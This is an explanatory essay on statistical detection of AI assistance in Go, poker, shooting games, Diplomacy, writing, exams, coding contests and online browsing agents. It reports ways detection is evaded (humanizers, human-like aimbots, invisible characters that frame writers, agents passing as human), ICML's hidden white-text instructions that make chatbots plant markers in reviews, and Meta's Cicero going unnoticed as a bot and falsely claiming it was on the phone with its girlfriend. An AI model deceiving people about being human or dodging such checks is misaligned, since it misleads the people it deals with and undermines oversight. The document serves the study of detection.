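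Another confession allows a more exact check. In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional used an engine in an online match against a leading player, and admitted it two months later. Shin and colleagues compared her first 50 moves in that match with her first 50 in each of her other 51 professional matches. Relative to the engine's choices, her moves lowered her winning probability by an average of 1.02 percentage points in the assisted match and 2.35 in the others. The test statistic for the difference was 4.23.

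That statistic relies on the spread of her moves in the assisted match, which was small because she made few large errors. A test of the honest-play hypothesis should use the spread of her honest moves, which was twice as large:

$$z = \frac{2.35 - 1.02}{\sqrt{4.30^2/50 + 4.30^2/2375}} \approx 2.2$$

About one honest match in 65 would score that high if the scores followed a bell curve. The small spread is also some evidence against her. Still, a player who had cheated would have fallen short of Regan's minimum of 2.5 for supporting evidence.

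### Honest players who resemble the engine

After 2016, professional Go players began to study with engines, and their play improved quickly. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo to evaluate 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. Move quality was nearly flat for 66 years and then jumped. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a similar change in how often people's moves matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero. The match rate rose over three centuries of recorded games, and it rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became public.

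In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) measured the quality of each player's first 15 moves in 24,973 professional games from 2015 through 2019. Before the first superhuman engine became public in February 2017, each move lowered the player's winning probability by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's choice. Afterward the loss was 0.756 points smaller on average, and eventually as much as 1.3 points smaller. Professional matches ban engines, so Choi and colleagues attribute the improvement to study.

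An investigator who used the older games as a baseline would mistake this study for cheating. The average loss over 15 moves had a standard deviation of 1.07 from one record to another. An honest player who improved by the average amount would therefore have an expected z-score, after $g$ games, of

$$\frac{0.756\sqrt{g}}{1.07} \approx 0.71\sqrt{g}$$

This reaches 2.5 after 13 games and 5 after 50. With an improvement of 1.3 points, it reaches 5 after 17 games. The true numbers of games needed are probably lower, because the figure of 1.07 includes differences between players and between years.

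A newer baseline is better, but if it ignored age, it could still be unfair to young players, whose extra study could look like occasional cheating. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones, and their rate of matching the engine's first choice rose by 3.1 percentage points more. In the running chess example, taking help on one move in ten raised the match rate by only 2.5 percentage points.

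Chess investigators leave out opening moves that players may have memorized. This would not be enough in Go, because memorization can't fully explain the improvement in human play. In the data for 1950 to 2021, 99% of games had departed from every earlier game by move 21, yet play also improved between moves 21 and 50. It improved even on moves that differed from the engine's choice, and on replies to opponents who had just departed from the engine's choices.

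Later moves may be safer to use. Shin and colleagues studied 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played between 2014 and 2020. They found that play had clearly improved in the first 50 moves of a game, but found no improvement between moves 51 and 140. The teacher's essay also reports no improvement after move 60. An investigator could therefore compare the middle of a game with older records, as Uberdude's choice of moves would have allowed. Professionals' moves also fall furthest short of the engine's in the middle of the game, so help there should stand out more.

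Go got a counterpart to Regan's human-choice model later than chess did. In 2024 KataGo's developers released a network that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rank, with separate settings for styles from before and after AlphaGo. These settings address both skill and changing fashion, but any AI-assisted moves in the training games would distort the network's predictions, and such moves are hard to remove from recent records. The study of opening strategies covers 31,559 human games from 2016 to 2024 and excludes all games with an AI player, but that filter can't catch games in which a person secretly consulted one.

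Cheating can distort the ratings as well. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe reports that cheaters had filled the top ranks of Asian servers and pushed strong honest players down. An honest player pushed down this way would look suspiciously good in any test that relies on rank.

### Poker

A poker player who always acted the same way with the same hand would reveal their hidden cards, so good strategy mixes actions at random. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player makes a final bet of $100, either with an unbeatable hand or as a bluff. The opponent must pay $100 for a chance to win $200, so calling breaks even when one bet in three is a bluff. Bluffing breaks even when the opponent folds half the time. A solver, a program that calculates such balanced strategies, would bluff and fold at these rates.

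At those rates, calling and folding are worth exactly the same to the opponent. Neither is the engine move, and neither loses anything, so a match rate and a measure like centipawn loss are both useless for a single decision. Evidence has to come from how often a player takes each action over many hands. If honest players call 40% of the time in this situation and a solver calls 50%, the average evidence per decision is

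$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} \approx 0.020 \text{ nats}$$

About 740 of these decisions would be needed to multiply the odds of guilt by 3.5 million. If one comes up every 100 hands, that is 74,000 hands. Evidence from other situations would reduce that number. But a cheat who consults a solver only for the largest pots would leave far less evidence, for the same reason as a chess player who takes help once a game.

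Poker has strong programs but no good measure of human skill. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017. Two years later Pluribus, which the university built with Facebook, played 10,000 hands against professionals at six-player tables. It won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, a big blind being the larger of the two compulsory bets. The standard error was 2.5, even though the researchers had used a statistical method to remove much of the luck. This superhuman program was therefore less than two standard errors above breaking even, which suggests that winnings are a slow way to rate an honest player and that using them to catch a cheat would be harder still.

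Bots that share a strategy are easier to catch because investigators can compare them with each other. In 2015 members of the poker forum Two Plus Two accused a group of accounts in PokerStars' Omaha games of being bots. The accounts had very similar betting frequencies over large numbers of hands. Comparing accounts doesn't require a model of how humans choose, but it is especially prone to the look-elsewhere effect, because among many pairs of accounts some will match closely by chance.

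Suppose honest players' frequencies for an action have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and two accounts match when their frequencies are within half a point of each other. Two honest players would match on one such statistic about 9% of the time, and on five independent statistics about once in 140,000 comparisons. Among 10,000 players there are about 50 million pairs, and about 360 of them would match on all five by chance. Ten independent statistics would reduce that to 0.003 pairs, but the statistics usually aren't independent, since a player who is cautious in one situation tends to be cautious in others.

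Poker sites call the use of a solver during play real-time assistance. In September 2020 the site GGPoker announced that it had banned 13 accounts for this, warned another 40, and confiscated about $1.2 million. Sites generally keep their detection methods secret, so outsiders can't estimate how many of the people they ban are innocent. Sites have better evidence than opponents, including every player's hidden cards and the timing of each action. But they face the same difficulty as Go investigators, because many serious players spend hours learning a solver's frequencies and can reproduce some of them without cheating.

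### Shooting games

In a shooting game, cheating software often helps with movement rather than choice. An aimbot points the weapon at an opponent, and a triggerbot fires when the sights cross one. Judging a shot doesn't require an engine, because the server records where the target was. An investigator can measure how far the shot missed and how long the player took to fire after the target appeared.

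Some shots are harder than others, just as some chess positions are. Fitts's law, a finding from psychology in the 1950s, gives the usual time to reach a target of width $W$ at distance $D$:

$$T = a + b\log_2\frac{2D}{W}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the person and the equipment. A quick hit on a wide, nearby target is ordinary, like finding a forced move.

Shots are plentiful, so errors in the baseline are a bigger problem than lack of data. Suppose a player's reaction times have a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. Software that saves 20 milliseconds per shot would produce an expected z-score of 5 after 156 shots. But a faster screen that saves an honest player 10 milliseconds would produce the same score after 625 shots, if the investigator didn't know about the screen.

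Valve, which makes the shooting game Counter-Strike, trained a neural network called VACnet on how players aim around the moment of each shot. The network sent suspicious cases to experienced players, who watched recordings and voted on whether the player had cheated. In 2018 Valve reported that these reviewers convicted in 80% to 95% of VACnet's cases, compared with 15% to 30% of cases from player complaints. These figures don't show how many cheaters VACnet missed. They may also overstate its accuracy, because VACnet was trained on earlier verdicts by the same kind of reviewer and could repeat those reviewers' mistakes.

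Software that imitates human aim is harder to detect. In *GAN-Aimbots* (2022), Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki tested one such program against automatic detectors and human reviewers. It improved players' results and largely evaded detection by both. Other software shows players where opponents are behind walls, but the players still do their own aiming, so aim data can't reveal it. The investigator has to look for players who keep reacting to opponents they shouldn't know about.

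### Cicero's 40 games

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same time, so success depends on persuading others and predicting whether they will keep their word. In 2022 Meta anonymously entered Cicero, a program that combines a language model with a planner, in an online league. Over 40 games against 82 people, Cicero averaged a score of 25.8%, more than twice its opponents' average of 12.4%.

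Meta found no in-game messages suggesting that anyone thought they were playing a program. One player mentioned afterward in a chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but this did not lead the rest of the league to detect it.

Most opponents had little chance to notice a pattern. The 40 games had 240 places for opponents, so each of the 82 people played Cicero about three times on average. Negotiation lasted only five minutes per turn, so short, abrupt messages were normal. Cicero's messages were also about the game, because it based them on its planned moves and filtered out many that made no sense. A failure once took it offline for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

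Cicero's results were not suspicious enough to give it away. It ranked second among the 19 participants who played at least five games, so one person did better. Its orders were also designed to resemble human ones. The planner looked for the order $a$ that maximized

$$u(a) + \lambda \ln P_0(a)$$

where $u(a)$ is the expected result and $P_0(a)$ is the probability that a human would give that order, according to a model trained on past games. An unusual order therefore had to promise a much better result than a common one. The purpose was to make Cicero a good partner for people, but a statistical detector would use the same probabilities to look for unusual play.

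An investigator with Meta's model might still have caught Cicero, since a player who always picks the highest-scoring order is more predictable than a person. The league had no such model and no program that could reliably evaluate an order whose value depended on private promises. It also knew Cicero only by its account names, so it had no earlier record of the player to compare the games with.

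## Exams, written work and code

A chess engine can estimate how far a move falls short of the best one, but nobody can measure this for writing, where the same point can be made well in many ways. Detectors of AI text therefore don't measure quality. Some measure how predictable the words are to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which gives a probability for every possible next word. Others are trained on examples of human and AI text to tell the two apart.

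A chatbot's writing stands out because of habits, such as favoring certain words, that the chatbot could lose without writing any worse. In chess, by contrast, a cheat who hides the engine's strength loses some of the advantage, because engines are detected by playing better than people.

### Measuring how predictable a text is

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that needs no training examples. A language model, Falcon-7B-Instruct, assigns a probability $q_i$ to each word in the text, given the words before it. The negative logarithm of $q_i$ is the word's surprise. AI text usually has a low average surprise, because language models choose words to which other language models assign high probabilities.

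Surprise alone is misleading, because it also depends on the subject. When GPT-4 wrote about a capybara who was an astrophysicist, the text was more surprising than most human writing. Binoculars corrects for this with a second, closely related model, Falcon-7B, which gives a probability $p_i(v)$ to every word $v$ that could have come next. The score compares the actual surprise with what it would have been, on average, if Falcon-7B had chosen the words:

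$$B = \frac{-\sum_i \ln q_i(x_i)}{-\sum_i\sum_v p_i(v)\ln q_i(v)}$$

Suppose both models give three possible next words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The expected surprise is 0.90. The most likely word has a surprise of 0.51, for a ratio of 0.57, and the least likely has a surprise of 2.30, for a ratio of 2.56. Dividing by the expected surprise adjusts for how forced each choice was, as the expected number of matches does in Regan's test.

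Human texts score about 1 on average, and Binoculars flags anything below 0.901. The capybara text scored 0.73. On news, stories and student essays, the detector caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts with a false-positive rate of one in 10,000. But it also scored the US Constitution at 0.76 and flagged three of eleven famous texts, because the models had practically memorized them. A low score means that a language model could easily have produced the text, but a human may still have written it.

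### Learning the difference from examples

Pangram, a commercial detector, is a neural network trained on labeled texts. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) explain how their company built it. They started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, before AI text was common, and set aside 4 million for testing.

For each human document in the training set, a language model wrote a "mirror" of the same length on the same topic. For a three-star restaurant review, for example, the model would write another three-star review of the same restaurant. Without the mirrors, the network might learn to identify AI text by its subject rather than by how it is written.

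Training on random examples soon stopped helping, because most of them were too easy. So Emi and Spero ran the trained network on the rest of the human documents, collected the ones it wrongly flagged, generated mirrors for those, and trained it again on the larger set. They repeated this until the network stopped improving. The false-positive rate on documents they had set aside fell from 2.29% to 0.02%.

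Accused students can't check how Pangram reached its result the way an expert working for an accused chess player can check the probability of each move. Emi and Spero themselves strongly discourage using Pangram as the only evidence of plagiarism.

### Whether detection is possible in principle

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on every detector, however it works. They measure performance by the AUROC, the chance that a random AI text gets a more suspicious score than a random human one (0.5 for a guesser). If $TV$ is the total variation distance between AI and human text, then

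$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + TV - \frac{TV^2}{2}$$

A detector's true-positive rate can't exceed its false-positive rate by more than $TV$, and it can't exceed 1. The formula gives the area under the highest ROC curve those limits allow. A $TV$ distance of 0.5 limits the AUROC to 0.875, and a distance of 0.2 limits it to 0.68. Catching 90% of AI texts with a 1% false-positive rate requires a distance of at least 0.89.

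The theorem holds for any two sources of text. To draw their pessimistic conclusion from it, Sadasivan and colleagues also had to assume that better language models write more like people. They supported this assumption by comparing four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The larger versions were closer to human text, at least after the researchers sorted all words into five groups so that they could measure the distance.

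Recent models don't fit this prediction when people use them in the ordinary way. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on passages of about 500 words. One of them, Pangram, flagged none of 495 human passages and caught all 297 that leading models had written from a simple prompt. The distance is at least the power minus the false-positive rate, so it must be close to 1 for passages like these. Chatbots have become much better writers, but they still don't write like typical people, perhaps because companies train them to be useful assistants rather than to imitate people.

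Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that even a small distance is enough if the investigator has many texts from the same source. With $n$ independent texts, the distance between the two collections is

$$TV_n = 1 - e^{-nI + o(n)}$$

where $I$, the Chernoff information, measures how much the two sources differ, and $o(n)$ is a correction that matters less and less as $n$ grows. If the distance for one text is $\delta$, the number of texts needed to reach an AUROC of $\epsilon$ is on the order of

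$$n \sim \frac{1}{\delta^2}\ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$$

For a distance of 0.1 and an AUROC of 0.99, the formula gives about 460 texts, times an unspecified constant. The sample sizes for chess involve the same square. The formula describes the hardest cases, though Chakraborty and colleagues present it as a requirement. For example, if one AI text in ten contained a phrase that no person ever writes, the distance would also be 0.1, but 44 AI texts would almost certainly include the phrase.

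They also cover texts that depend on each other. If the texts fall into groups, such as topics, with $c_j$ texts in group $j$ and a dependence of $\rho_j$ between them, the requirement becomes

$$n \sim A + B + \sqrt{AB}, \qquad A = \frac{1}{\delta^2}\ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}, \quad B = \frac{1}{\delta}\sum_j (c_j-1)\rho_j$$

Both results assume that the detector has exact models of how people and the program write, and that all the texts come from the same source. The second assumption is reasonable for an automated social media account with thousands of posts. But a teacher usually has only one essay to judge. Even with more essays, the assumption fails if the student used AI for one in ten, just as it fails for a chess player who takes help on one move in ten.

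### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching passages by four AI models. The table gives the false-positive rate for each of three commercial detectors, followed by the range of its miss rates across the four models. The miss rate is the share of AI passages that the detector did not flag.

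| Text | Average words | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 967 | 0% / 0% | 0.45% / 0–3.2% | 0.25% / 0–0.6% |
| News | 460 | 0.08% / 0–0.3% | 1.0% / 0–1.7% | 0.26% / 0–1.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% / 0–0.5% | 2.4% / 0.5–5.0% | 1.7% / 0–1.6% |

These figures make the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and type of text using the same passages they then tested. On Amazon reviews shorter than 50 words, the false-positive rate was 1.9% for Pangram and 3.0% for GPTZero, and Originality.ai returned no score for some of the short passages. The fourth detector, a free one trained on GPT-2's output, flagged about 95% of human passages at a threshold of 0.5. One detector's results are therefore a poor guide to another's performance.

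AI-written text is harder to detect when the model is asked to copy someone's style. Epoch AI showed models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Among detectors, Pangram missed 10% of these pieces, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. For scientific writing, the miss rates were between 24% and 29%. Originality.ai also flagged 4% of the human passages as AI-written, mostly fiction.

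Programs called humanizers rewrite AI text to get it past detectors, and some work much better than others. In Jabarian and Imas's test, a humanizer called StealthGPT made GPTZero miss about half or more of the AI passages in most genres, but Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. A year later, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested a different humanizer, Undetectable AI, on abstracts of academic papers. Both Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96% of the AI versions. The researchers didn't check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their scientific meaning, and changing a number or a name may make an abstract useless.

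*Humanized but Still True?* (2026) was designed to look for such errors. It also tested five detectors, none of them the commercial ones above, and only one had an AUROC above 0.8 on AI-styled rewrites by current models.

Paraphrasing can also lead to false accusations against human writers. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set nine detectors to flag 1% of human documents, then ran the documents through a paraphraser. One detector, Binoculars, then flagged 14% of them, and the others flagged between 0% and 20%. Inserting invisible characters made Binoculars flag 62%, so someone could frame a writer without visibly changing the text.

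### Drafts that mix human and AI writing

Many schools and journals let people use AI to correct their language but not to supply the ideas. A detector used to enforce such a rule has to distinguish a human draft that AI polished from one that AI wrote, even though a language model chose many of the words in both.

Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested AI-text detectors on peer reviews of research papers. Pangram caught 98.3% of fully AI-written reviews and GPTZero caught 95.8%. Pangram flagged 0% of the human reviews and GPTZero flagged 1%, although these reviews were public and may have been in the detectors' training data. When a language model had only polished a human review, Pangram labeled it as AI 3.1% of the time and GPTZero 3.4%. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, had over 75,000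 reviews in 2025, so if every reviewer had used AI only for polishing, a 3% rate would have meant about 2,250 false accusations.

Karr and colleagues found a much bigger problem, with Pangram flagging 64% to 80% of AI-refined abstracts and GPTZero flagging 38% to 49%. The two studies' results probably differ because they gave the model different instructions. Saha and colleagues told it to keep the structure and content, and discarded reviews that had grown by more than a quarter. Karr and colleagues asked for better prose with at least some changes, which allows a complete rewrite. Two students who both say they only used AI to polish an essay could therefore face very different risks of being flagged.

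Newer detectors treat AI editing as a separate category, with mixed results. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), one simple classifier told AI-written text from AI-edited text 93% of the time, but told edited text from purely human text only 70% of the time. A detector designed to measure editing did better on the second task than the first. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports catching 90% to 100% of AI-written reviews while labeling at most 3% of polished ones as AI-written. *MixDetect* (2026) estimates how heavily AI edited each word, which is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict for applying a rule about how much help is allowed. None of these methods can show whose ideas are in the text, since a student can rewrite a chatbot's argument in their own words.

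Saha and colleagues report that the 2026 NeurIPS track for position papers rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, for heavy use of AI. Pangram divided each paper into short passages, and the organizers rejected papers in which it flagged a large share of the passages, at least half in the strictest case. They also considered what authors had declared about their use of AI.

This should protect authors who only polished their papers if errors in different passages are independent. With a 3% error rate and 20 passages per paper, more than half of the passages would be wrongly flagged in about one in 400 billion papers. But if the errors occur because 3% of authors have a style that always looks like AI after polishing, 3% of polished papers would be rejected. Saha and colleagues warn that they can't tell from their data which is closer to the truth.

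Another conference, ICML, avoided the problem in 2026 by hiding instructions in white text in the papers it sent to reviewers. A reviewer wouldn't see them, but a chatbot given the file would read them and put a hidden marker in its review. Because the organizers choose the marker, they can calculate how often an honest reviewer would produce it by chance, without a model of human writing. Their calculation limits the chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews, which deals with the look-elsewhere effect. A reviewer can still escape detection by deleting the marker or by describing the paper to the chatbot instead of uploading it.

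### Non-native writers

In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues found that detectors labeled more than half of a set of English essays by non-native writers as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a follow-up that points to the cause. The detectors flagged far fewer of the non-native writers' essays after ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary, and more of the eighth-graders' essays after ChatGPT simplified it. The detectors treated predictable text as a sign of AI, and simple words are predictable.

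Newer detectors mostly avoid the earlier mistake of flagging non-native English writers' work as AI-generated. Pangram flagged none of the 91 essays from the 2023 study, none of 3,907 by school students learning English, and 0.09% of 5,600 by Asian undergraduates. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a forum for English learners, whether or not their grammar had been corrected. The developers ran these tests, but that alone doesn't explain such a large improvement. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. The evidence that detectors misjudge autistic writers is so far anecdotal.

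Non-native writers may still be flagged more often because they have more reason to use AI for translation or grammar. It is hard to establish why a detector flags one group more than another, as differences between academic fields show. Pangram flagged 27% of theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025 but 2% of chemistry abstracts. It flagged none from 2013 to 2015 in any field, so a simple bias against theologians' prose is unlikely. Recent theology authors may have used AI more, or the detector may be more sensitive to AI editing in theology. These explanations can't be separated without knowing which authors used AI, and nobody does.

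### Estimating the AI share of a whole collection

A detector that is too inaccurate to judge one document can still be good at estimating how much of a collection is AI-written. Suppose a detector flags 10% of human documents and 60% of AI ones, and that 2,000 of 10,000 documents are AI-written. It will flag about 800 human documents and 1,200 AI ones, so 40% of its accusations will be false. But an analyst who knows the two error rates can work backward from the 20% of documents flagged:

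$$\text{AI share} = \frac{0.20 - 0.10}{0.60 - 0.10} = 20\%$$

The standard error is only about 0.8 percentage points, because the errors on individual documents largely average out.

Researchers usually get the share from word frequencies instead. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) gives the method. If $P(x_i)$ is the probability of sentence $x_i$ in human writing and $Q(x_i)$ is its probability in AI writing, the estimated share is the $\alpha$ that maximizes

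$$\sum_i \ln\big[(1-\alpha)P(x_i) + \alpha Q(x_i)\big]$$

*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports an error below 3.5% in earlier tests of this approach.

Adding more documents doesn't correct a wrong baseline. If the detector in the example really flagged 12% of human documents, the estimate would be 23% however large the collection was. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) checks for this with words that AI should not affect. It projected how many papers in 2024 would have used certain words if earlier trends had continued. The actual number exceeded the projection by 5.9% of all papers for one group of words that chatbots favor, and by 0.6% for the comparison words "red", "blue" and "yellow".

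By contrast, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that 89% of papers in a large biomedical archive involved AI assistance at the end of 2025. The two figures cover different years and collections, and counting a few words that AI favors misses any AI help that doesn't use them. Neither figure is the share of papers that AI wrote. Pangram's maker, however, claimed that AI fully generated 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference. Saha and colleagues think that 21% probably includes reviews that AI only partly wrote.

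### Multiple-choice exams

Multiple-choice exams are closer to chess, because every question has a correct answer. Exam boards can use the Rasch model described earlier to calculate the probability $P_i$ that an honest candidate of a given ability answers question $i$ correctly. Person-fit statistics measure how well a candidate's answers agree with these probabilities. A common one starts with the log-likelihood of the answers, where $u_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

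$$\ell = \sum_i \big[u_i\ln P_i + (1-u_i)\ln(1-P_i)\big]$$

An exam board can convert this to a z-score in the same way as a count of chess matches.

Suppose an exam has 20 easy questions, which a candidate should get right 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which they should get right 30% of the time. The expected total is 24. If the candidate gets 12 easy and 12 hard questions right, the total is exactly as expected, but the log-likelihood of that pattern of answers has a z-score of −5.3. The candidate may have seen the answers to some hard questions in advance. Unlike a simple count of how often a chess player's moves match an engine's, this statistic takes the difficulty of each item into account.

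Person-fit statistics can catch some kinds of selective assistance but not complete assistance, whereas in chess complete assistance is usually easier to catch than selective assistance. A chess investigator knows the player's rating from earlier games, but an exam board usually has to estimate ability from the exam itself. Someone who copies every answer from a chatbot gets nearly everything right, which is what the model predicts for a brilliant candidate.

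Response times provide a second check. A standard model is

$$\ln t_i = \beta_i - \tau + \varepsilon_i$$

where $t_i$ is the time spent on question $i$, $\beta_i$ is how long the question usually takes on a logarithmic scale, $\tau$ is the candidate's speed, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random variation. If a candidate should need 90 seconds and the variation has a standard deviation of 0.5, answering in 20 seconds gives a z-score of −3.0. A fast wrong answer is probably a guess, but a run of fast correct answers to hard questions suggests that the candidate already knew them.

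Looking up answers during the exam leaves a different trace. Typing a question into a chatbot takes about as long for an easy question as for a hard one, so the candidate's response times may hardly vary with difficulty. A cheat can avoid this by waiting longer before answering harder questions.

Some organizers control the exam room rather than rely on statistics. In December 2025 the Britain-based Association of Chartered Certified Accountants announced that it would end most remote exams from March 2026 because of cheating.

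### Programming contests and job interviews

Programming contests are even more like chess. Contestants have ratings, a computer checks every solution, and AI outperforms people. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, the main university contest, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems under contest conditions, while the best human team solved 11.

What contests lack is a large number of decisions. Suppose a contestant rated 1500 faces six problems rated 1000, 1300, 1600, 1900, 2200 and 2500. If the Elo formula gives the chance of solving each one, the contestant should solve 2.2 on average. Solving all six honestly would happen about once in 770,000 contests, so copying everything from an AI is easy to spot. Solving at least four would happen about once in 34, so a contestant who gets help with only one or two problems could easily have been lucky. (The z-score for four is 2.4, which on a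 bell curve would mean one in 129, but the bell curve is a poor guide with so few problems.)

The code itself offers more evidence, but a short solution may leave little room for personal style once the programmer has chosen the method. Hans and colleagues didn't test Binoculars on source code. In September 2024, Codeforces, a large contest site, banned contestants from giving problems to an AI, but still let them use AI to translate the problem statement and for minor help with completing code. This rule has the same weakness as rules about polishing, because the finished program may not show which kind of help the contestant had.

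Remote job interviews provide even less data for a statistical test, because an interviewer may ask only one or two questions and has no rating for the candidate. In an experiment published in January 2024, the practice-interview site interviewing.io had candidates secretly use ChatGPT. They passed 8 of 11 interviews with well-known questions and 6 of 9 with modified versions, but only 3 of 12 with newly written questions. No interviewer reported suspecting anything. New questions helped because ChatGPT struggled with them, so they probably help less now that models have improved. In June 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would hold at least one interview round in person.

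## Software agents acting online

An AI browsing agent is a language model connected to a web browser. It reads a page, decides what to do, and clicks, scrolls and types until it has completed a task, such as booking a flight or posting a comment. Website owners want to recognize agents because some of them scrape content, buy up tickets or test stolen passwords. Some owners also want to charge for automated visits.

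Chess-style tests don't work for most online tasks. A person can pick the cheapest direct flight as well as any program can, for example, so a perfect choice isn't suspicious. Detectors therefore rely mostly on telemetry rather than on the decisions themselves, while chess sites use telemetry only as a supplement.

### What the telemetry shows

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded how agents and people behaved on a website built for the study. It tested seven agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. Each agent made 1,000 visits to book a flight, shop, or post in a forum, and 56 students did the same three tasks.

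Cursor movement was one of the clearest signals. When a person moves a mouse, the browser records a stream of positions along a slightly curved path. The agents' pointers jumped straight to the place they clicked, leaving no such path. Some agents also scrolled by jumping directly to the part of the page they needed.

Typing rhythm was just as revealing. Browser Use, an open-source agent, typed about 65 characters a second. Meta's Manus typed about 18 a second, or roughly 220 words a minute. Other agents pasted their text or filled in the field without pressing any keys. ChatGPT Agent pasted with the Windows shortcut even when its browser reported it was running on a Mac.

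Reaction time is harder to interpret. An agent can act within milliseconds once it has a plan, but it has to wait for the language model to produce one, so its actions may come in bursts with pauses between them. The agents typically finished a task within three minutes, though one, Skyvern, took up to ten minutes to book a flight.

The order of actions on a page can also identify an agent. The agent Skyvern repeatedly typed an answer, deleted it, and typed another with the same meaning. Hours of activity are useful for accounts with a long record, since an account that posts around the clock for weeks is unlikely to be run by one person. But an agent that works only when its owner gives it a task will be active at the same times as its owner.

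Browser traits include the screen size, installed fonts and time zone. ChatGPT Agent runs on OpenAI's computers, and its browser always reported a single font and 13 processor cores. An agent that runs on its owner's laptop has mostly the same browser traits as its owner, so these traits are a weaker signal for detecting local agents.

Telemetry can provide evidence much faster than chess moves can. Suppose only one human keystroke in 100 comes within 20 milliseconds of the previous one. If keystrokes were independent, four that fast in a row would multiply the odds of automation by 100 million. In the running chess example, it took about 115 moves to multiply the odds by 3.5 million, even with help on every move. But keystrokes aren't independent, and a password manager can fill in a whole field at once for an honest person. The timing shows that the text wasn't typed by hand, but not who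 chose it.

Telemetry shows how an action was carried out, so it can detect a program acting alone but not a person who follows a program's advice by hand. If someone asks a chatbot which of two job offers to accept and then types the reply to the employer, the cursor path, typing and browser all belong to a person, although a program made the decision. When someone tells an agent exactly which shoes to buy, the person makes the decision and the program carries it out.

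### How accurate the detectors are

Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to sort visits into eight groups, one for each agent and one for people. They measured its accuracy with the $F_1$ score, which combines precision $P$, the share of the classifier's labels that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of each group that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table gives the classifier's scores on visits it had not seen, where 1 is a perfect score. For the first row, the classifier had trained on other visits for the same three tasks, and for the other rows it had trained on only two of the tasks.

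| Test visits | Behavior only | Behavior and browser traits |
|---|---|---|
| All three tasks | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Forum, new to the classifier | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Shopping, new to the classifier | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Flight booking, new to the classifier | 0.63 | 0.97 |

The drop on new tasks shows that the classifier had partly learned what each agent does on a particular page. It may have made some of the errors by confusing one agent with another, which wouldn't matter to a site that only wants to know whether a person is present.

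Browser traits are probably less useful for detecting agents than the experiment suggests. The researchers ran the local agents on a few laboratory computers, while the students used their own, so a classifier could do well by recognizing those few machines. Wang and colleagues warn that people and agents may share browser traits in practice, even though they didn't in this experiment.

The experiment also included too few people to establish a low false-positive rate. The final test used about 109 human visits, and the classifier with all the features got every one right. Even if those visits were independent, a classifier with a true false-positive rate of 2.7% would make no errors on them about one time in 20. If one visit in 100 came from an agent, a detector with that rate would flag nearly three human visits for every agent visit. The students are also a narrow sample. People who navigate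 by keyboard because of a disability may leave no cursor path, and phones have no cursor.

### Agents the detector has never seen

A website will be visited by agents that didn't exist when its detector was trained. FP-Agent isn't designed to name an unfamiliar agent, since it can only choose among the groups it was trained on. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this. They trained four detectors to separate people from older, scripted bots, then ran the detectors on 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a browser.

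| Detector | Agent sessions passed as human |
|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 39.1% |
| Transformer | 34.5% |
| Random forest | 30.0% |
| XGBoost | 0% |

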